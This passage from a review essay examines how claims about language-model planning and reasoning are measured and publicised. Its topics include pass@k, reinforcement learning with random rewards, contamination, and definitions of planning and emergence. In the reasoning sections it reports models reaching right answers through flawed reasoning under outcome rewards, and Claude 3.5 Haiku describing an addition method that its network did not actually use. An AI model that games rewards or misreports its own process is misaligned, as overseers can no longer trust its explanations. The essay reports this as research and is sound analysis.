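A single score may also combine abilities that improve at different rates. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open language models 1,040 questions about parts of planning. They compared statistical models of the answers, some with one underlying ability and some with several. The statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities, and it multiplied the chance of success on each to get the chance of a right answer.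 Strength in one ability therefore doesn't make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 90% chance on one and a 20% chance on the other would get 18% of such questions right.

Huang and colleagues found that models answered questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes, better when they were larger and reasoned in writing. Their answers to questions about the whole task, such as whether any sequence of actions can ever reach a given state, barely improved. This fits o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals in 2024. But the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the leading models may not have this weakness.

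### How an accurate finding became a false one

The low scores from 2022 to 2024 were accurate. Corrêa's group reproduced them, with GPT-3.5 solving none of their tasks and GPT-4.1 solving none of the disguised ones. The error was generalizing from "these models cannot plan" to "language models cannot plan", which also covers models that did not exist yet.

Differing definitions of "language model" obscure part of this step. Valmeekam and colleagues classed o1 as a "large reasoning model", and their title treats the two as separate kinds of system. Under that definition, "LLMs can't plan" could remain true forever, because any model that learned to plan would count as something else. Corrêa's group calls GPT-5 and Gemini language models, as most people do. A reader who takes the 2024 title in this ordinary sense will wrongly conclude that language models can't plan.

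Papers also spread the broad version of the claim when they cite earlier work. The October 2026 revision by Armony and colleagues states in the present tense that language models "still struggle" to plan reliably. One of its two sources is *PlanBench*, which tested GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Monti and colleagues cite the 2024 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues for a similar statement. Both papers leave the year of the models out of the claim.

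The early scores have held up better than the early explanations for them. Approximate retrieval is still a reasonable account of why GPT-4 solved a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones, but it has been refuted as a limit on all language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have retrieved plans for 134 new tasks from existing text, since the tasks were new and full of random strings, and it gave no sign of recognizing their domains. It may well have recalled general strategies, but applying a known strategy to a new problem is a large part of what automated planners and people do.

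Kambhampati's argument from constant time per token applies at most to answers a model gives immediately, because a reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, so its total computation grew with the length of that plan. Kambhampati's footnote about written steps might exempt reasoning models, but the claim would then be much narrower than the paper's title.

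The recommendation to use a checker has held up best. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa's 360 tasks, so a user who needs a guarantee that a plan is valid still has to check it with other software. Models can now often find valid plans without a checker, so its role is to catch the invalid ones.

### Open problems in mathematics

Even new planning tasks resemble old ones, so a sceptic can always suspect that a model has seen something similar. Unsolved mathematical problems are a stricter test, because their solutions can't be in the training text. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

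By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture said that any map built from polynomials that meets a simple condition has an inverse that is also built from polynomials. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. That hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed.

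These results refute the strongest versions of the claim that language models cannot reason. They could not have come from a system that only repeated or lightly adapted solutions from its training data, or from one whose long arguments always broke down. The systems had read the earlier work on these problems, but so had human mathematicians, so this does not change the conclusion.

The results are much weaker evidence of reliability, because a solved conjecture is a single event. Estimating a success rate would require knowing how many other problems the same system tried and failed to solve, and how many attempts it made at this one. It would also help to know how much of the work was done by people, other software and the model itself, because "found with AI" can describe very different mixtures.

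It is also unclear how these systems find their proofs. A system might generate many approaches and discard the bad ones, or follow a promising idea from the start. Tao's remark makes it unlikely that blind enumeration produced the Jacobian counterexample, but a well-guided search through many candidates remains possible. A finished proof also doesn't show whether the network planned the argument before writing it. Because a proof is written reasoning, these successes don't conflict with the finding that a model may be unable to reverse a fact or combine two invented facts when it has to answer immediately.

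## Baselines and number of attempts: does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

DeepSeek R1 solved about eight times as many of Corrêa's planning tasks as GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning may have taught models like R1 to reason, or the base model (the model before this training) might already have been able to find the same answers, but only rarely. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2025, and their results depend heavily on how many attempts they allow and how well they measure the base model.

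### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers start with problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without checking the steps in between. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes each solution's score, subtracts the average for all the solutions to that problem, and divides by their standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution counts as +1.7 and each wrong one as −0.6.

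If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 92% of the time when the model has a 1% chance of solving it on each attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning.

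### Several attempts at each problem

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If two of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain neither, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test.

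A model that is right 1% of the time scores 1% at k = 1 and about 92% (1 − 0.99^256) at k = 256.

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and never solves another 10. After training, it has an 80% chance per attempt on each of 70 of these 100 problems and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
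|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 36% | 70% |
| 30 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 89% | 70% |

At one attempt, training appears to have made the model twelve times as good. At 100 attempts, it appears to have made it worse.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

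They also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did raise scores at every k. The study was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

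Their evidence that training makes good answers more frequent is strong, but their evidence that it narrows what a model can solve is less uniform. If two equally good models differed on four AIME questions, all four differences would favour the base model by chance one time in 16. The researchers trained one base model with six different algorithms and tested the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. With 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, slightly above the base model's 96.2%.

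The narrowing became clearer with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of GRPO, the score on 821 new problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3% with one attempt per problem but fell from 68.3% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. The base model scored 69.1% with 256 attempts.

### Longer training on more kinds of task

A team at NVIDIA suspected that such experiments had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of task. The team used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, and included logic puzzles and other tasks outside mathematics. The title of the team's 2025 paper states that this "expands reasoning boundaries".

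Four of ProRL's authors later worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which tested ProRL models and their starting model on about 3,400 questions, with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once.

The results varied between tasks. On a difficult version of graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, the first ProRL model solved 96% of the problems on one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On another version, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts, which is the kind of result the ProRL paper had claimed. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL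 solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

Larger models lost fewer questions. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16 and lost 23, a split that two equally good models would often produce. In a more controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same dataset in two ways. Fine-tuning on example solutions maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. So narrowing is common, but a model can become more accurate without it.

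### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Allowing thousands of attempts also makes it possible to get AIME questions right by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost always succeed in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts on AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3% and the first ProRL model scored 83.3%, both lower than random guessing would achieve.

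A language model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to be right by luck, even though models do not guess evenly across all the numbers. The same study found that reinforcement learning makes final answers less varied, so some of the base model's lead at large k could come from lucky answers.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and manually checked the solutions to the hardest problems. Of the 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved only rarely, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. On AIME, five of six did, leaving out an ambiguous case.

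One of the two AIME solutions they print as correct shows why this judgement is difficult. The question asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model sets up a correct equation but calculates one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. A grader checking every line would reject this solution, though one judging the method might accept it.

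Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed counting an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under the stricter rule, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because the base model's training data predates the questions. But there was little difference on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

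Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. They had it check each solution several times and read some of the difficult cases themselves, but occasional misjudgements can still matter over 1,024 attempts. The model might also have been stricter with the base model's less polished writing. The result is good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates what this base model could solve by sound reasoning. But it covers only one main pair of models, so it doesn't overturn the programming results, where passing a set of tests by luck is much harder.

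They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. That assumption fails when a shortcut reliably produces the right answer. Late in their training run, a substantial share of the right answers to easy questions still had flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly concluded that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that the written steps affect the answer or let a reader verify it.

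### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising experiment in the dispute removed the information from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training:

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
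| Random solutions, half of the time | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. In Llama and OLMo models, the random and wrong-answer rewards almost never raised scores and sometimes lowered them.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect partly to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average, but clipping limits the two directions unequally, which favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers disabled clipping, the consistent gain disappeared. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards the one that had been more likely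 at the start.

For this Qwen model, a likely habit was writing Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in as many as 95.6% after training with random rewards. Answers with code were right much more often than those without, so writing code more often raised the score.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains mainly to contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced consistent improvement. Shao's results also support this explanation, since random rewards helped much less on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models.

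The two explanations are compatible, because training could strengthen both a useful habit and memorized answers. Both may also be incomplete. Chen et al. (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even without contamination, and *Checking the Checkers* describes evidence of gains outside the Qwen family.

These results show that a large gain on an old benchmark is not evidence of a new ability, and Shao and colleagues now say in their revised abstract that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The results also seemed at first to support the view that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities. But they don't show that correct rewards work in the same way as random ones, especially since only correct rewards helped consistently on the new arithmetic problems. Contamination can also favour the sceptics because,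 as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, training has less room to improve the base model's score if memory has already raised it.

### Scores that change without any training

The measured gain also depends on the base model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao's, and found that most had understated that score. Possible causes included unsuitable sampling settings, tight length limits and programs that failed to recognize correct answers in an unexpected format. In some cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model had in a better test.

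They put the base score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 at about 64% rather than 49.4%. From that baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21 points to about 7, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29 to about 14. These smaller figures are rough, because a better test might also have raised the trained models' scores.

Shao's team had itself shown how sensitive the base model was to prompting. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a passage of meaningless filler text produced an even larger gain of 19.4 points, almost as large as the gain from random rewards. A fair baseline would therefore at least give the base model a good prompt.

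Small benchmarks add more uncertainty. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The seed determines which tokens the model picks during the test, and the weights stay the same, unlike in Zhao's experiments, which repeated the training. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 points, and scores varied most on AIME 2024 and another small test. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

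Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models under uniform conditions, the gains from reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 all fell within the chance variation in their starting model's scores. Gains that small could still be real, but establishing them would require averaging many runs rather than comparing one or two. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when applied directly to base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, though the resulting models often still scored below versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

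Pass@k can be noisier than average accuracy. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds and eight answers per question. On one competition, pass@8 was 46.7%, 33.3% and 50%, while average accuracy ranged only from 20.4% to 27.1%. With n and k both eight, the formula has only one set of answers per question and can't average over several. Yue's curves have the same weakness at their largest k, where n also equals k, although with hundreds of attempts fewer questions are likely to depend on a single lucky answer.

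### What would count as a new ability

Reinforcement learning cannot add a new ability if that means producing something the base model could never produce, because a language model normally gives every possible token, and so every finite solution, a nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues therefore define a question as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a stated threshold under stated sampling settings. Finding no success in 8,192 attempts shows, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below about 0.04%, but not that it is zero.

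A workable definition of a new ability needs two thresholds, one for the trained model and one for the base model. For example, the trained model could count as having a new ability if it solves a kind of problem at least half of the time and the base model does so less than once in 10,000 attempts. The test would have to use new problems, give the base model the best prompt and settings anyone can find, and count a solution only if the reasoning is correct as well as the answer. Other thresholds would be equally legitimate, but researchers would have to choose them before seeing the results.

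Under such a definition, making existing skills more reliable can create a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time, independently of the others. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it would succeed 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that training a model on small tasks it can already solve lets it build longer solutions that were absent before. Whether training appears to sharpen an old skill or add a new one therefore depends on whether one looks at single steps or whole problems.

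k should also depend on how the model will be used. Someone who wants one reliable answer from a chatbot benefits when accuracy on a single attempt rises from 12% to 96%, even if the base model could have found the same answers with enough attempts. A programmer with a complete set of tests can run thousands of attempts and keep one that passes, so they are worse off if training makes the model lose rare solutions.

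The dispute continued through 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argued in June that a suitable ordering of training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, and in October *Checking the Checkers* still called the cause of the random-reward gains an open question. For open models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of the measured benefit is greater reliability on problems the base model could sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning also adds some new ability, mostly outside mathematics, and often makes models lose rare solutions. These findings may not hold for the leading commercial models of late 2026, whose developers can train them on far more problems for far longer. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on those models without access to their base models.

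## From result to headline: definitions, titles and publicity

The dispute about reinforcement learning was partly about what counts as a new ability, which no experiment can decide. "Plan", "emergent" and "reason" cause similar trouble because researchers use each word for several different claims, and a title is usually too short to define it.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers who reported that language models couldn't plan meant that the models rarely produced valid sequences of actions for tasks such as Blocksworld. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used "planning" to mean only choosing a word some time before writing it. The team worked at Anthropic and studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

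The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the poem's second line. Anthropic says they had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" more often and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected activity for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

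Lindsey and colleagues present good causal evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance. How often it does so is less clear, because they found signs of this planning in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their tool may have missed it in the others, or the model may not always plan.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the discovery as contrary to the view that models are autocomplete machines that only predict the next word. Claude still predicts one token at a time, but the experiment shows that its prediction can depend on a word it has not reached yet. This ability has little bearing on whether a model can solve Blocksworld problems, which require finding a series of actions that each make the next one possible.

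Researchers also disagree about what counts as planning a word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation that causes the model to write the later word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). They don't accept being able to read a future word from the network's activity as sufficient evidence, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning anything. One of their tests begins "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this consistently. In rhyming couplets, even that model showed little backward planning.

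Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models, including some from the Qwen3 family, and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism" present from 1 billion parameters. Their definition, like Hanna and Ameisen's, has a forward and a backward part, so the contrast between the two papers comes mostly from their tests. Hanna and Ameisen pushed the model towards a new rhyme and found that the line it then wrote led to that rhyme no better than its original line did. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model finish what was left. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

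The second test is easier to pass, because the line only has to help a little and the first line is no longer there to suggest a different rhyme. Some of the effect may come from the topic. A first line ending in "light" could lead to a second line about the evening, which is likely to end in "night" even if the model never planned it. Maar and colleagues partly address this by steering models towards other rhymes, which changed the second lines to match. But they calculated the steering from whole lines with a given rhyme, so it could carry some of the topic too.

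Results also depend on which position in the text researchers test. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma models, while steering on the last word before it worked in every model they tested. A team that tested only the line break might conclude that most models don't plan their rhymes.

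*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes the stricter requirement that the future word influence every token leading up to it. Read literally, this could exclude Gemma 2 9B, because Maar and colleagues found that its rhyme plan affects the wording only at certain points, usually near the end of the line.

### Emergence without a leap

Both sides in the dispute over emergent abilities were mostly arguing about jumps in scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) instead uses "emergence" as physicists and biologists do, to mean a reorganization of a system that allows a new, simpler description of it. For example, engineers can predict how a fluid behaves from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without following each molecule.

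A sudden jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that only works once it is complete. Its performance jumps when someone adds the last piece, but nothing has emerged. To show that an ability has emerged in a language model, researchers would have to find a compact representation inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights.

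Krakauer and colleagues give a possible example that involves no increase in model size. A transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

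Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard in their survey and note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue haven't been tested against it. An ability can therefore count as emergent under the 2022 definition without anyone knowing whether it meets this standard. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found at least four uses of "emergent properties". One of them includes properties the model learned directly from its training data, provided the developers didn't know that, so whether a property is emergent depends partly on what the developers knew.

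*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses "emerges" in yet another way. Hanna and Ameisen report that performance on the "a" or "an" task increased smoothly among the mid-sized models. Someone who knew only the earlier disputes would misread both "planning" and "emerges" in the title.

### Right answers, right steps and the process inside

"Reasoning" can refer to getting right answers, to writing correct steps, or to a particular process inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a right answer and correct steps, but the steps did not match the process inside the network. The model answered that 36 + 59 is 95. One path in the network estimated that the sum was near 92, another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that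 it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Claude's answer is right and its explanation would satisfy a teacher, but the explanation doesn't describe what the network did. A researcher who checks answers or written steps would count this as a success, but one who requires the written steps to cause the answer would not, even though the network's internal method is a sensible way to add. When Mirzadeh's group concluded from falling scores that models lack "genuine logical reasoning", it used evidence about answers to support a claim about the models' internal process.

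Even "right answer" can be ambiguous, because textbook logic and everyday reasoning sometimes give different answers. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 short inferences and labelled each one by both standards. In textbook logic, "you must tell the truth" implies "you must tell the truth or lie", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Most people would reject that inference, but most would infer "you may have cake" from "you may have cake or fruit", which standard formal systems don't allow.

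The two standards conflicted on 120 of the 200 items. On these, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the textbook label 79% of the time and the everyday label 18% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, agreed with them 30% and 70% of the time when told to write out its steps. Combining these figures with the results on the other 80 items gives the following scores for the whole set:

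| How the answers are marked | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| By textbook logic | 88% | 54% |
| By everyday inference | 51% | 78% |

The same answers could therefore support a headline calling either model the better reasoner. The models differ in more than the standard they assume by default. gpt-oss-20b's answers matched the textbook label 99% of the time when the prompt asked for strict formal logic, but matched the everyday label only 51% of the time when it asked for the everyday interpretation.

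The everyday labels are less certain than the textbook ones. Ozeki and colleagues took them from well-known examples in logic and linguistics, and acknowledge that they have not yet checked them against the judgments of many people. In one item, the inference is from "you may take the train" to the conclusion that you may also not take it. People would usually assume this, but many might hesitate to say that it "follows", the word used in the prompt.

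### Whether the model was trying to answer

Marking an answer as wrong also assumes that the text was an attempt at a correct answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that this assumption fails for base models, which have only learned to continue text. A textbook might print a question, a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. A base model that follows this pattern might write "C. The answer is incorrect because...", and a scoring program that reads only the "C" would record an error in reasoning.

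Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," from which it follows that Sam made dinner. The other replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner", from which it does not follow that Ann had lunch. There were 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most of the models usually completed both kinds by naming the person who had appeared only once and repeating what the prompt said about that person, which gives a valid conclusion in the first case and a fallacy in the second. Chan and colleagues argue that neither result is evidence of logical ability or of a failed attempt at logic.

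The experiment is good evidence that a base model may produce a valid conclusion for reasons unrelated to the conclusion's validity. It is weaker evidence that base models can't distinguish valid from invalid inferences, because they may have an ability that this prompt doesn't bring out. The experiment also did not compare the base models with versions trained to follow instructions, so it doesn't show how much difference that training would make.

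Chan and colleagues accept that a base model's benchmark scores often predict how well it will do after further training, but they argue that the later improvement may combine better reasoning with a greater tendency to answer the question. This also affects the dispute over reinforcement learning, since some of a base model's failures on a single attempt may be responses that don't address the question.

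Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, also studied 13 base models, but looked at abilities that a difficult test format might hide. In one of their problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer. They asked models to write the answer, and separately compared the probabilities the models gave to the right answer and the tempting one. They made similar comparisons for number patterns, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage.

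The less demanding method generally gave better results. The difference shrank as models got larger in three of the four areas, but the trend was not statistically significant on problems like the one about the coat. A small model can therefore appear to lack an ability because it cannot handle the way the question is asked, which is another reason the size at which an ability "emerges" depends on the test.

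Some of the gap could come from guessing, however. A model that knows nothing will choose correctly between two options half the time but will almost never write the right answer by luck. As models improve, this difference would shrink even if the test format did not hide any ability. The grammar test avoids the problem because guessing gets 50% with either method. The gap shrank there too, although only just significantly (p = 0.046).

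### Press coverage of "mirage" and "illusion"

The title of the paper on emergent abilities by Schaeffer's group was a question. Ten days after the paper appeared online, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published an article about it under the headline *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which turned the question into a statement. The article reported that most metrics reveal "a continuous, linear growth" in ability. The paper had found that the listed emergent abilities showed leaps under only a few metrics, which does not establish how performance grows under the rest.

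According to another heading, artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, "will be foreseeable", which the paper had not tested. Both the university's writer and Schaeffer exaggerated. The article quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but his paper had explicitly left open whether models can have emergent abilities.

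The claims about Apple's puzzle experiments were exaggerated more quickly. In June 2025 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Apple's paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, had gone viral on the social network X. One widely read post said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". The paper had only suggested a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning, based on four puzzles.

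VentureBeat's article was mainly about Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and came out when the reply did. The site said it was not prepared to call Apple's researchers wrong and reported that some observers still took the original results seriously. But it overstated the reply by writing that asking for a program instead of a list of moves "eliminated the collapse entirely", although Lawsen's small test covered only one puzzle.

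The article came out too early to include Lawsen's correction to his calculation of answer length or Apple's evidence that most Tower of Hanoi failures began with a wrong move. It correctly reported a real flaw, the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but anyone who read only this coverage would have got too simple an explanation for the failures.

VentureBeat quoted critics who thought Apple was trying to lower expectations because its own AI products trailed its rivals', and noted that the paper appeared just before the company's annual developer conference. The suggested motive is conjecture and has no bearing on whether the models made the mistakes.

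### Whether corrections reach later papers

A paper can change after others have begun to cite it. Balesni's group replaced *The Two-Hop Curse* with a more cautious title, and Apple removed the impossible puzzles from its paper. Titles can also become bolder. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* has nearly the same abstract as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and is apparently an earlier version of it. Both abstracts say that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, but a reader would expect this only from the first title.

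Old findings can also be repeated after the models they describe have been superseded, as in the planning papers by Armony's and Monti's groups. In January 2026, Maar and colleagues wrote that various studies show that "current" models have limited explicit planning abilities, citing work from 2023 to 2025. GPT-5 had already matched a standard planner by the time they wrote this.

Other authors do pass on the qualifications. Krakauer and colleagues say Schaeffer's result applies to "some of the capabilities" and add that other studies question how general it is. Chan and colleagues mention reasoning as an "emergent" property of language models and cite dissenting papers in a footnote. These examples show that authors sometimes pass on qualifications and sometimes omit them. Finding out which is more common would require counting citations before and after a correction.

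### Incentives and the case for bold titles

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a partly automated review of papers on the limitations of language models from 2022 to early 2025. The number of such papers grew even faster than research on language models as a whole, and by 2025 they made up more than 30% of that research.

These figures show that the field publishes a fair amount of criticism of its own models. They don't show that the criticism is exaggerated, because a paper on limitations can be accurate. They also don't explain why such criticism has grown. Researchers may study failures because more people now depend on these systems, because surprising failures are easy to demonstrate and publish, or for both reasons. Journals, conferences and social media plausibly reward sweeping claims, but these figures don't test that.

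Exaggerating failures can also do harm. Before most of these disputes began, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) urged caution in reporting how language systems fail. Hu and Frank cite it for the point that both overclaiming and underclaiming can be dangerous. A hospital or a company may trust an unreliable system because its successes were inflated. If its failures were exaggerated, people may be unprepared for something the system can already do, or will be able to do a year later.

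There is still a good case for bold titles, because they give other researchers something definite to test. "Language models can't plan" is easy to understand, and a single model that plans well would refute it. "Language models have difficulty with some planning tasks under certain conditions" would be true of almost any model, so researchers would have little reason to try to refute it. Apple's paper drew detailed criticism within weeks, and its critics found a flaw in the test that might have gone unnoticed for years in a less prominent paper.

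A memorable name also helps researchers find each other's work. At least seven later papers use "reversal curse" in their titles, and together they tested explanations, remedies and other kinds of model. Perhaps a duller name would have attracted fewer of them. The bold name did little harm, because the failure is nearly total under the conditions that Berglund's group tested, and later teams reproduced it in newer models. "Can't plan" was just as memorable, but it didn't specify a model or a date, and it was outdated within about a year.

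## Ways to settle disputes sooner

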